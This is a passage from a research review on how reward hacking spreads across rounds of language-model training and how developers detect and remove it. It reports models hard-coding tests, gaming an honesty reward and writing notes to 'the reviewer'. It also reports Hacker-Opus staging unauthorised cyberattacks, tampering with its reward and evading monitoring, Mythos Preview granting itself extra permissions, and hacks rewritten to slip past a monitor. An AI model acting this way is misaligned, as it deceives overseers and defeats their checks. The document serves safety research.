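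The first result, Proposition 4.1, follows directly. A monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often whether or not B is a hack. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

Proposition 4.2 covers the case in which developers know that hacks exist but not which outputs they are. The hack could be output A or output B, and the record would be the same either way. For any monitor and any accepted output, there is a possible set of correct labels under which the monitor misjudges that output at least half the time.

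Proposition 4.3 shows that the record alone cannot guarantee even a reduction in hacking, which would not require identifying every hack. An update that makes B less likely without making A less likely is an improvement if B is the hack, but if A is the hack, the same update makes correct outputs less likely and keeps the hacks. No method that relies only on the record, including KL penalties and other ways of restraining the policy, can guarantee the right result in both cases.

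Rescoring old outputs with a repaired verifier would help detect drift, because its verdicts could differ from the earlier ones. Running more rounds with the same verifier would only make the record longer.

The proofs deliberately exclude outside knowledge of what makes an output correct, but real monitors often have it. For example, a programmer who sees a print statement where a check should be knows something is wrong. The proofs no longer apply once such knowledge rules out one of the competing explanations. The models that looked for hacks in TRACE had this kind of knowledge too. The propositions are therefore a strong argument against relying on reward curves or gradients alone, but a weak one against monitors that read the outputs.

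### Using audits to correct the policy

Moya and colleagues' remedy adds information from audits, which reveal whether particular accepted outputs are correct. Let h be the direction in which a small change of the weights most increases the probability of audited hacks, and g the direction that most increases acceptance by the verifier. At each step, training continues as usual but also moves the weights against

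h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.

Subtracting the second term removes the part of h that would affect acceptance, so the verifier's acceptance rate grows as fast as before, at least for a small step. Accepted outputs are either hacks or correct, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct outputs.

The researchers proved a limit on the hacked share q at time t under continuous training:

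q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacking. The influence of the initial hacks fades exponentially. If the pressure continues, some hacking can remain, up to D/(4λκ), and a stronger correction lowers this limit. The proof requires that audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and that the correction stays effective throughout.

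Partial audits were enough to prevent the hacking in their digit-replacement experiment. The table shows averages over five runs, tested on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
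| GRPO with correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. A simpler correction that moved directly against h reached similar final accuracy (98.4% with full auditing). The more complex version mainly worked faster. After five of the 20 iterations, it had reached 85.0% on a separate set of prompts, while the simpler one had reached 65.6%.

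The audits in this experiment were ideal because a program supplied perfect labels and every accepted output was equally likely to be audited. In a simpler simulation, where the researchers chose in advance which outputs to audit, hacking remained common when they audited only a small share. Human auditors make mistakes, as the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments did, and audits by people as error-prone as those judges would reward the same errors again.

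### Early hacking rates can mislead

In the odds model, the time a hack takes to spread depends on both its starting share and its advantage, a. A hack that starts at 4% with a = 1.2 becomes the majority in round 18, while one that starts at 0.1% with a = 3 does so in round 7. A developer who measures a low rate of hacking before training might therefore be wrongly reassured.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the starting rate of hacking was also a poor guide in real training. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models could hack by writing their own weak tests in one environment and by hard-coding the answers to visible examples in the other. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled outputs were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the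 start reached onset later than models that had hacked less.

Sometimes a failure that was less common early in training was the one that spread. In the environment with visible examples, many early programs passed the examples but were simply wrong, and few had clearly hard-coded the answers, yet hard-coding later dominated the training. A developer who had looked only at the most frequent early failures would have overlooked it.

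The training set-up made a large difference. Sampling more outputs per problem could make hacking start earlier, and starting with easy problems tended to do the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks, as in the hard-prompt example.

To predict the onset, they built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct output, a hack or some other failure on each problem. After each simulated step, it updates these probabilities S according to

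new S ∝ α · S + β,

where α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and β adds the influence of outputs on other problems. The simulator learned these values from ten runs of the smaller model. The researchers then tested it on eight new set-ups with the larger model. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Five actual runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much.

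The simulator also helped the researchers choose four orderings of the training problems that delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. This is strong evidence that hacking can be predicted within a known environment. But the simulator requires earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that already recognises the hack. The researchers also did not test it on a sequence of models trained on one another's outputs.

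A falling hacking rate can also be misleading. In all five repetitions, Wu and Tang's two models went through a lull of about 15 steps before the print-statement hack took over. If a round had ended during this lull, developers checking the outputs would have found mostly genuine attempts and might have concluded that training had stopped the hacking. A filter designed to catch the earlier test rewrites could also have missed the print statements.

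To test why the hacking returned, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the model made genuine attempts for a shorter time before the hacking returned. How long a low hacking rate lasts may therefore depend on whether the next round's problems are still within the model's ability.

### A hacking model can look aligned

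Developers also use general behavioural tests, which can miss hacking if the tests contain nothing to exploit. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic described Hacker-Opus, an Opus-class model they had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

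Hacker-Opus learned to hack during training, and it also misbehaved outside the training tasks. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to obtain answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The checkpoint from before this training never carried out such attacks. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or no high reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or attempts to sabotage research, unlike in Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking. One of them wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model was misaligned.

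This was a single long run, so it does not show that the problem builds up over time. But it suggests that a severely misaligned model could pass the checks in every round if developers use tests that contain no grader. Real audits can also fail. Anthropic reports that its testing before release did not detect the misalignment it later found in several security incidents.

### What developers can measure

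The most direct protection is to keep a fixed reference, such as the first model, a set of prompts and a set of audited answers. Comparing later models with the first model also takes fewer audits than comparing each with the one before it. Suppose again that a hack starts at 1% and its odds double each round. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first round's increase at the usual 5% significance level, developers would need to audit about 2,400 outputs each from the first model and the round-one model. By round three, a comparison with round two takes about 650 outputs from each model, while a comparison with the first model takes about 150.

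*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a fixed starting point to detect hacking. Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 evaluation problems twice. The researchers count the outputs that the judge accepts but the correct answers show to be wrong, and sort them by type. They record the start of an exploit only when its share is at least five percentage points above its step 0 level in two consecutive checks. This keeps them from counting the judge's original mistakes as hacking or raising an alarm over a single unlucky sample.

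A test of the true reward, such as a second set of unit tests, has to stay out of training. Developers should also avoid using it to select examples or checkpoints, because selection would turn it into another proxy. Deng and colleagues used such a test suite to separate correct programs from those that passed only because of a loophole.

The evaluation must also give the model a chance to hack. Wu and Tang measured the hacking rate with write access to the tests, and programming ability without it. An evaluation without write access can reveal a decline in programming ability, but not whether the model would cheat if it could.

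Measurements of a model's internal activity might provide another fixed reference. Wu and Tang used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to find a direction in this activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. A score based on this direction separated hacks from other outputs with an AUC of 97.0 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Scores for unrelated properties, such as formality, had AUCs of only 51 to 57. The direction barely changed during training, even in models that learned to hack, so developers could keep using the one from the original model. Wu and Tang tested this on two small models and within single runs.

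Average rewards can hide a change that is obvious in the full distribution, which is why Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. Suppose that 2% of outputs are hacks that score 10 and the rest average 6, for an overall average of 6.08. If the share of hacks rises to 15% and the rest fall to an average of 5.5, the overall average rises to 6.18. A developer who saw only the averages would conclude that the model had improved slightly. A histogram would show more than seven times as many outputs at the top score and lower scores among the rest.

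Breaking results down by type of prompt can reveal a change that affects only some types. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the word was still too rare to seem alarming. The company found the connection to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when it saw that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

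## Ways to stop hacks from being carried over

After detecting a hack, developers still have to remove it from whatever would carry it into the next training round. A measure that works on one carrier may not affect the others.

### Rolling back the weights

The most direct way to remove a hack from a model's weights is to return to a checkpoint from before the model learned it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage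 honesty.

Anthropic changed the environments to prevent the model from learning the same behaviour again and resumed training from the earlier checkpoint. Without these changes, the same rewards would probably have produced the same habits.

The rollback lost little training progress because the company noticed the problem early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had not detected the tendency to hack until late in training. A rollback also has to go back far enough. Suppose a hack makes up 10% of accepted outputs when developers notice it, and its odds have been doubling every day. Three days earlier, it already made up 1.4%. A small sample from that checkpoint might contain no hacks, but the model would still produce enough of them for reinforcement learning to amplify.

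The company has not published hacking rates from before and after the rollback, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the direct effects of reward hacking on Mythos Preview as mitigated but not eliminated. Restarting every round from the supervised model, which worked best in the iterated RLHF experiments, is in effect a scheduled rollback. Neither kind of rollback removes hacks from the outputs that the discarded model has already written.

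A hack learned from the fine-tuning data is present in every checkpoint of the later reinforcement learning run. Khalifa and colleagues tried to suppress such a hack in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to rewrite the checking function in Countdown-Code. A prompt that banned changing the tests suppressed the hack quickly but damaged the model. With a strict ban, the model stopped solving problems altogether, and with a milder one, its true reward levelled off near 40%.

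Penalizing hacks worked better. A hack earned 1 − p points instead of 1, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than an honest failure, which earned nothing. All three penalties still held hacking below 20% while the model kept improving at the task. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

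Penalizing hacks requires detecting them during training. In Countdown-Code this was easy, because the model could hack only by changing a file, and a program could compare the files before and after. For most tasks, only less reliable detectors are available. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it protected a model during training.

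### Reviewing the tasks

A clean model can learn a hack again if the task pool still rewards it. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for exploitable rewards and for prompts that did not match what the reward measured. Anthropic found numerous problems, which the developers fixed, but some flawed environments still got into training.

By spring 2026, the company was building environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on every flag, and new flaws appeared faster than anyone could fix them. The company also found that some reward code had been able to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview,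 and the same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Rewards and environments had to follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs.

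The 10% includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share of environments with exploitable rewards was smaller. But a model can also learn to hack from a broken task, as in Jose and Stastny's experiment with incorrect tests.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 environments have a flaw, the monitors flag 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five. Then 28 flawed environments stay in training, 10 that the monitors missed and 18 that reviewers dismissed. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

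Anthropic considers this work a major reason why its production models are unlikely to engage in more dangerous kinds of reward seeking. It has not tested this directly, since it did not train the same model without the review. Hacker-Opus shows how much harm hackable environments can do together, but not how much of that harm the review prevents.

Developers can also add training environments that discourage a behaviour. When Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, it sometimes gave itself extra permissions or worked around obstacles destructively. The company added environments that penalised these actions and did not reward finishing the task. A reward for finishing could have taught the model to do the same things less visibly.

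### Keeping judges and monitors independent

New labels on the latest outputs can correct a reward model, and length penalties can offset a known bias toward long outputs. Both depend on someone recognising the error, so developers need at least one check that training has not influenced.

Anthropic keeps its monitors out of the reward for this reason. When a monitor detects a problem, the developers look for the cause and build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem. They use this evaluation to compare possible fixes, and they take the training data for the fix from a source other than the monitor or the evaluation. They can then use the original monitor as an independent test of whether the fix worked.

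Monitoring cannot be fully separated from training, because developers change the training in response to what the monitors detect. If they kept adjusting it until an alarm stopped, they would be selecting models that don't set off the alarm. Auditing a random sample of outputs is a useful second check if the auditors can recognise the hack.

### Filtering the examples

Filtering training data matters across releases as well as within one. Mythos Preview's early training included transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic describes this inherited influence as the main indirect pressure it knows of on how Mythos Preview words its reasoning.

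The company monitored episodes during reinforcement learning and used the same tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. It tested the monitoring on a varied set of realistic hacks. The monitoring caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. The hacks it missed included doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

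Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them harder to spot. A single rewrite lowered the detection rate but never enough to prevent an alarm. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between attempts, it got about 40% of the hacks below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against the monitor. That argument is fair for a single training run but weaker for a filter that developers use over many rounds, because each new model then learns only from the hacks that the filter missed.

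In the odds model, it matters whether a filter misses hacks at random or always misses the same kind. Removing nine in ten hacks at random every round reduces a hack's advantage, a, from 2 to 0.2, so the hack dies out. But if the filter always misses one kind of hack, that kind spreads as if there were no filter. With a = 2, a kind that starts as one in a thousand accepted outputs becomes the majority in round ten.

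Filtering worked very well in Countdown-Code, where a program could recognise every hack. Khalifa and colleagues point out that it also required fewer exact checks than rewarding correctness directly, because a filter checks each stored example once instead of checking every output in the run. They recommend filtering wherever such a check is possible, and penalties elsewhere.

### Correct examples that still teach hacking

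A filter can remove every hacked output and still leave data that encourages hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as a hack. The model was told to pass the tests even if it had to hack, and it wrote special cases 28% of the time.

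They then built a training set from only its honest solutions. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that a language model judged not to be hacks, and removed by hand two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these, with or without the original instruction, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

Two models were trained only on examples that ended in an honest solution. The one trained with the instruction hacked less than before. The one trained without it hacked significantly more, nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks, with the instruction.

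The likely cause is the reasoning in the examples. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that one was wrong. Such thoughts are a response to the prompt when it includes the instruction, but without the instruction the model learns to think about passing tests unprompted, and some of these thoughts lead to hacks.

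The effect also depended on how much a model hacked before training. Training on the same examples without the instruction made GPT-4o hack more but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates of hacking. Even for those two, leaving out the instruction gave worse results than keeping it. The effect on other models suggests that readable content in the examples was at least partly responsible, not just a hidden signal of the kind found in *Subliminal Learning*.

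This is a small experiment on one type of task, and the researchers did not test examples with the reasoning removed. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Still, the experiment helps explain when filtering is enough. In Countdown-Code, nobody asked the teacher to cheat, so most of its correct solutions probably came from honest attempts. Data from a model that already hacks often would be more like Azarbal and colleagues' data.

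Developers could also filter the reasoning, but removing every trace that mentions a hack favours traces in which the model considered a hack without writing it down. Anthropic avoids training against monitors of its models' reasoning, although it did let some filters for fine-tuning data read the reasoning of earlier models.

### Accumulating data and adding real data

Developers can also add each round's examples to the old ones instead of replacing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) lists cumulative datasets among the proposed remedies for model collapse. If developers keep the original data, later copying errors cannot replace it.

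Adding each round's outputs to the earlier training data, instead of replacing it, also slows the spread of a hack. Take the odds model with a = 2 and hacks starting at 1%, and suppose each round adds the same number of accepted outputs. In round seven, hacks make up 7% of newly accepted outputs, compared with 56% if each round replaces the data. In round ten, they make up 10%, compared with 91%. The growth is roughly linear instead of exponential because each new batch is a smaller share of the training set.

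Accumulating data also slows recovery. Suppose developers repair the scorer after round seven, so that *a* falls to one half. The hacked share returns to 1% within seven rounds with replacement, but with accumulation the share in the stored data falls only from 4.3% to 3.2% over the same period. Developers who accumulate data therefore need to rescore the old examples after every repair. Pooling old and new preference labels worked well in the iterated RLHF experiments, but a reliable labeller had supplied all of those labels.

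Accumulation alone also lets the share of real data shrink. If each round adds as much data as the original set, the original data makes up only a tenth of the total after nine rounds. Fu and colleagues proved that adding synthetic data helps each model generalise from its own training set but moves successive generations further from the real data.

Real data protects less well against faulty selection than against model collapse. Wei and Zhang extended Ferbach and colleagues' model of curated retraining to include malicious users, such as people hired by a competitor to pick bad outputs. A fraction φ of the selections follows the malicious users' reward, and the rest follow the true reward r. If a share m of each round's training data is real, the long-run expected value of e^r is at least

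E_real[e^r] + (φ/m) · C.

The first term is the value for the real data. C is the lowest covariance, in any round, between e^r and the same quantity for the malicious users' reward. If the outputs those users favour also tend to be good, C is positive and the model ends up better than the real data despite the interference. If C is negative, the guaranteed value is lower than the real data's. Raising the share of real data from 10% to 50% cuts this possible shortfall to a fifth if C stays the same.

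Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence on its own. Their formula gives only a lower limit, so a negative C means the model might get worse but won't necessarily do so.

A flawed scorer can have the same effect as the malicious users, and the covariance C can then change sign during training. While most outputs fail, even a flawed scorer mostly scores good outputs above bad ones, so C is positive. Once the failures have disappeared, only hacks and correct outputs remain, and C becomes negative if the scorer scores hacks higher. Real data could therefore seem sufficient in early rounds but prove insufficient later, which agrees with the clean-data threshold in the odds model.

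Diluting bad examples can also confine their effect to certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of general questions. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 clean conversations after the insecure code worked better, but the rate was still about ten times as high with the coding prompt (0.41%) as without it.

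These experiments measured broad misalignment in models that had not been trained to exploit a reward. If hacks behave the same way, clean data could appear to solve the problem on a general test while the model still hacks on the coding tasks where it learned to.

### Inoculation prompting

Some hacks will get past every filter. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from them. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that requests or permits the hack, and they leave it out when people use the model. The model can then learn to hack when told to, rather than in general.

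In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that all hard-coded the result of a visible test. In one condition, the prompts asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. The resulting model hacked less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it even did better than before training. The researchers suggest that it learned useful things from the hacked programs, such as correct syntax.

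The method worked in three other settings, including one with flattering answers to mathematics questions. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse. Instructions that made the untrained model misbehave most also tended to protect best, which gives developers a way to choose among them. Small changes in wording can matter, though, since replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in one instruction made it far less effective.

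Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, showed in small experiments that when two traits occur together in a model's training data, the model can learn one without the other. This might help when a flaw comes with good answers, like the "AI" keyword in Hahm and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

Developers have to know about a hack before they can describe it in a prompt. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

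### Whether inoculation leaves the hack in place

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured how often models hack when a user requests it after training. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 30 billion parameters, on hard-coded programs, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. The table gives the share of answers that hard-coded the result on new problems.

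| Model | No inoculation, hack not requested | Inoculated, hack not requested | Inoculated, hack requested | Original model, hack requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

Inoculation greatly reduced hacking under ordinary prompts, but hacking returned when the prompt asked for it. For Gemma, this is weak evidence that training taught the hack, because the original model already hard-coded results when asked. Qwen and OLMo became more than twice as likely to hard-code results when asked, which suggests that they had learned the hack and associated it with the instruction.

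Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English instruction with a new token, a vocabulary entry that users cannot type. Developers train the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour, use it for inoculation, and delete it before release. Requests in English then produced hard-coding in 29.7% of Qwen's answers and 10.4% of OLMo's, but 73.7% of Gemma's. The researchers conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than removing it. In tests with harmful advice, an automated search with access to the weights found prompts that restored much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo.

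GRAFT directs what the model learns from flagged examples into extra parameters, then deletes those parameters. With GRAFT, Gemma and OLMo hard-coded no more than 5% of results when asked to. But they wrote fewer correct programs than with ordinary inoculation, at 32.3% instead of 67.0% for Gemma and 49.9% instead of 60.3% for OLMo. The method failed on Qwen, which wrote almost no correct code afterwards.

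The remaining 5% of hacks under ordinary prompts may matter more for carry-over than what users can request, because reinforcement learning can amplify even rarer hacks, as it did in Countdown-Code. Africa and Holmes did not test what happens when an inoculated model goes through another round with a flawed reward.

Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may also come from using a fixed prompt, whatever its content. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that models tied both wanted and unwanted traits to the training prompt, so both became weaker without it. Varying the prompt's wording restored the wanted traits but brought back more of the unwanted ones. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when their meaning was the opposite. Training GPT-4.1 on its own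 outputs reduced this problem but did not remove it.

Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny told models in training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The models still learned to hack, but they scored about as low for broader misalignment as models that had never hacked. The researchers note that another group found no measurable benefit in a similar test. When Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation in Countdown-Code, hacking almost disappeared once they removed the instruction, but the model's true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Anthropic uses inoculation as a backup to its environment checks and monitoring.

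Inoculation can also create a new risk for the next round's data. An inoculated run produces transcripts in which the prompt permits the hacks, and Anthropic's monitoring missed one of the test hacks for this reason. If developers later train on such transcripts without the prompt, they reverse the inoculation. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on hacks after removing the instruction that had encouraged them increased hacking more than any other condition they tried. Developers who use inoculation should therefore store the prompt with every transcript or keep those transcripts out of later training.

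The table lists the main measures by the carrier they act on.

| Measure | Carrier | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Weights | Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments | Leaves stored outputs untouched, and no hacking rates are public |
| Penalise detected hacks | Weights | Khalifa and colleagues kept hacking below 20% while the model improved | Needs a detector that keeps working during training |
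| Review and recertify environments | Tasks | Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments | Reviewers dismissed some correct flags |
| Collect new labels and pool them with old ones | Judges | Four rounds of simulated RLHF made reward models harder to exploit | Labellers may miss the hack |
| Filter out hacked examples | Data | Khalifa and colleagues kept later hacking near zero | Filters miss some kinds of hack, and correct examples can still teach hacking |
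| Accumulate data instead of replacing it | Data | In the odds model, 7% hacks in round seven instead of 56% | Slows recovery after a repair |
| Add real data | Data | Fu and colleagues proved that it bounds the error in model collapse | Wei and Zhang found no guarantee when selection works against the true reward |
| Inoculation prompting | Data that passes the filter | Africa and Holmes measured about 5% hard-coding instead of 87 to 99% | The hack returns on request |
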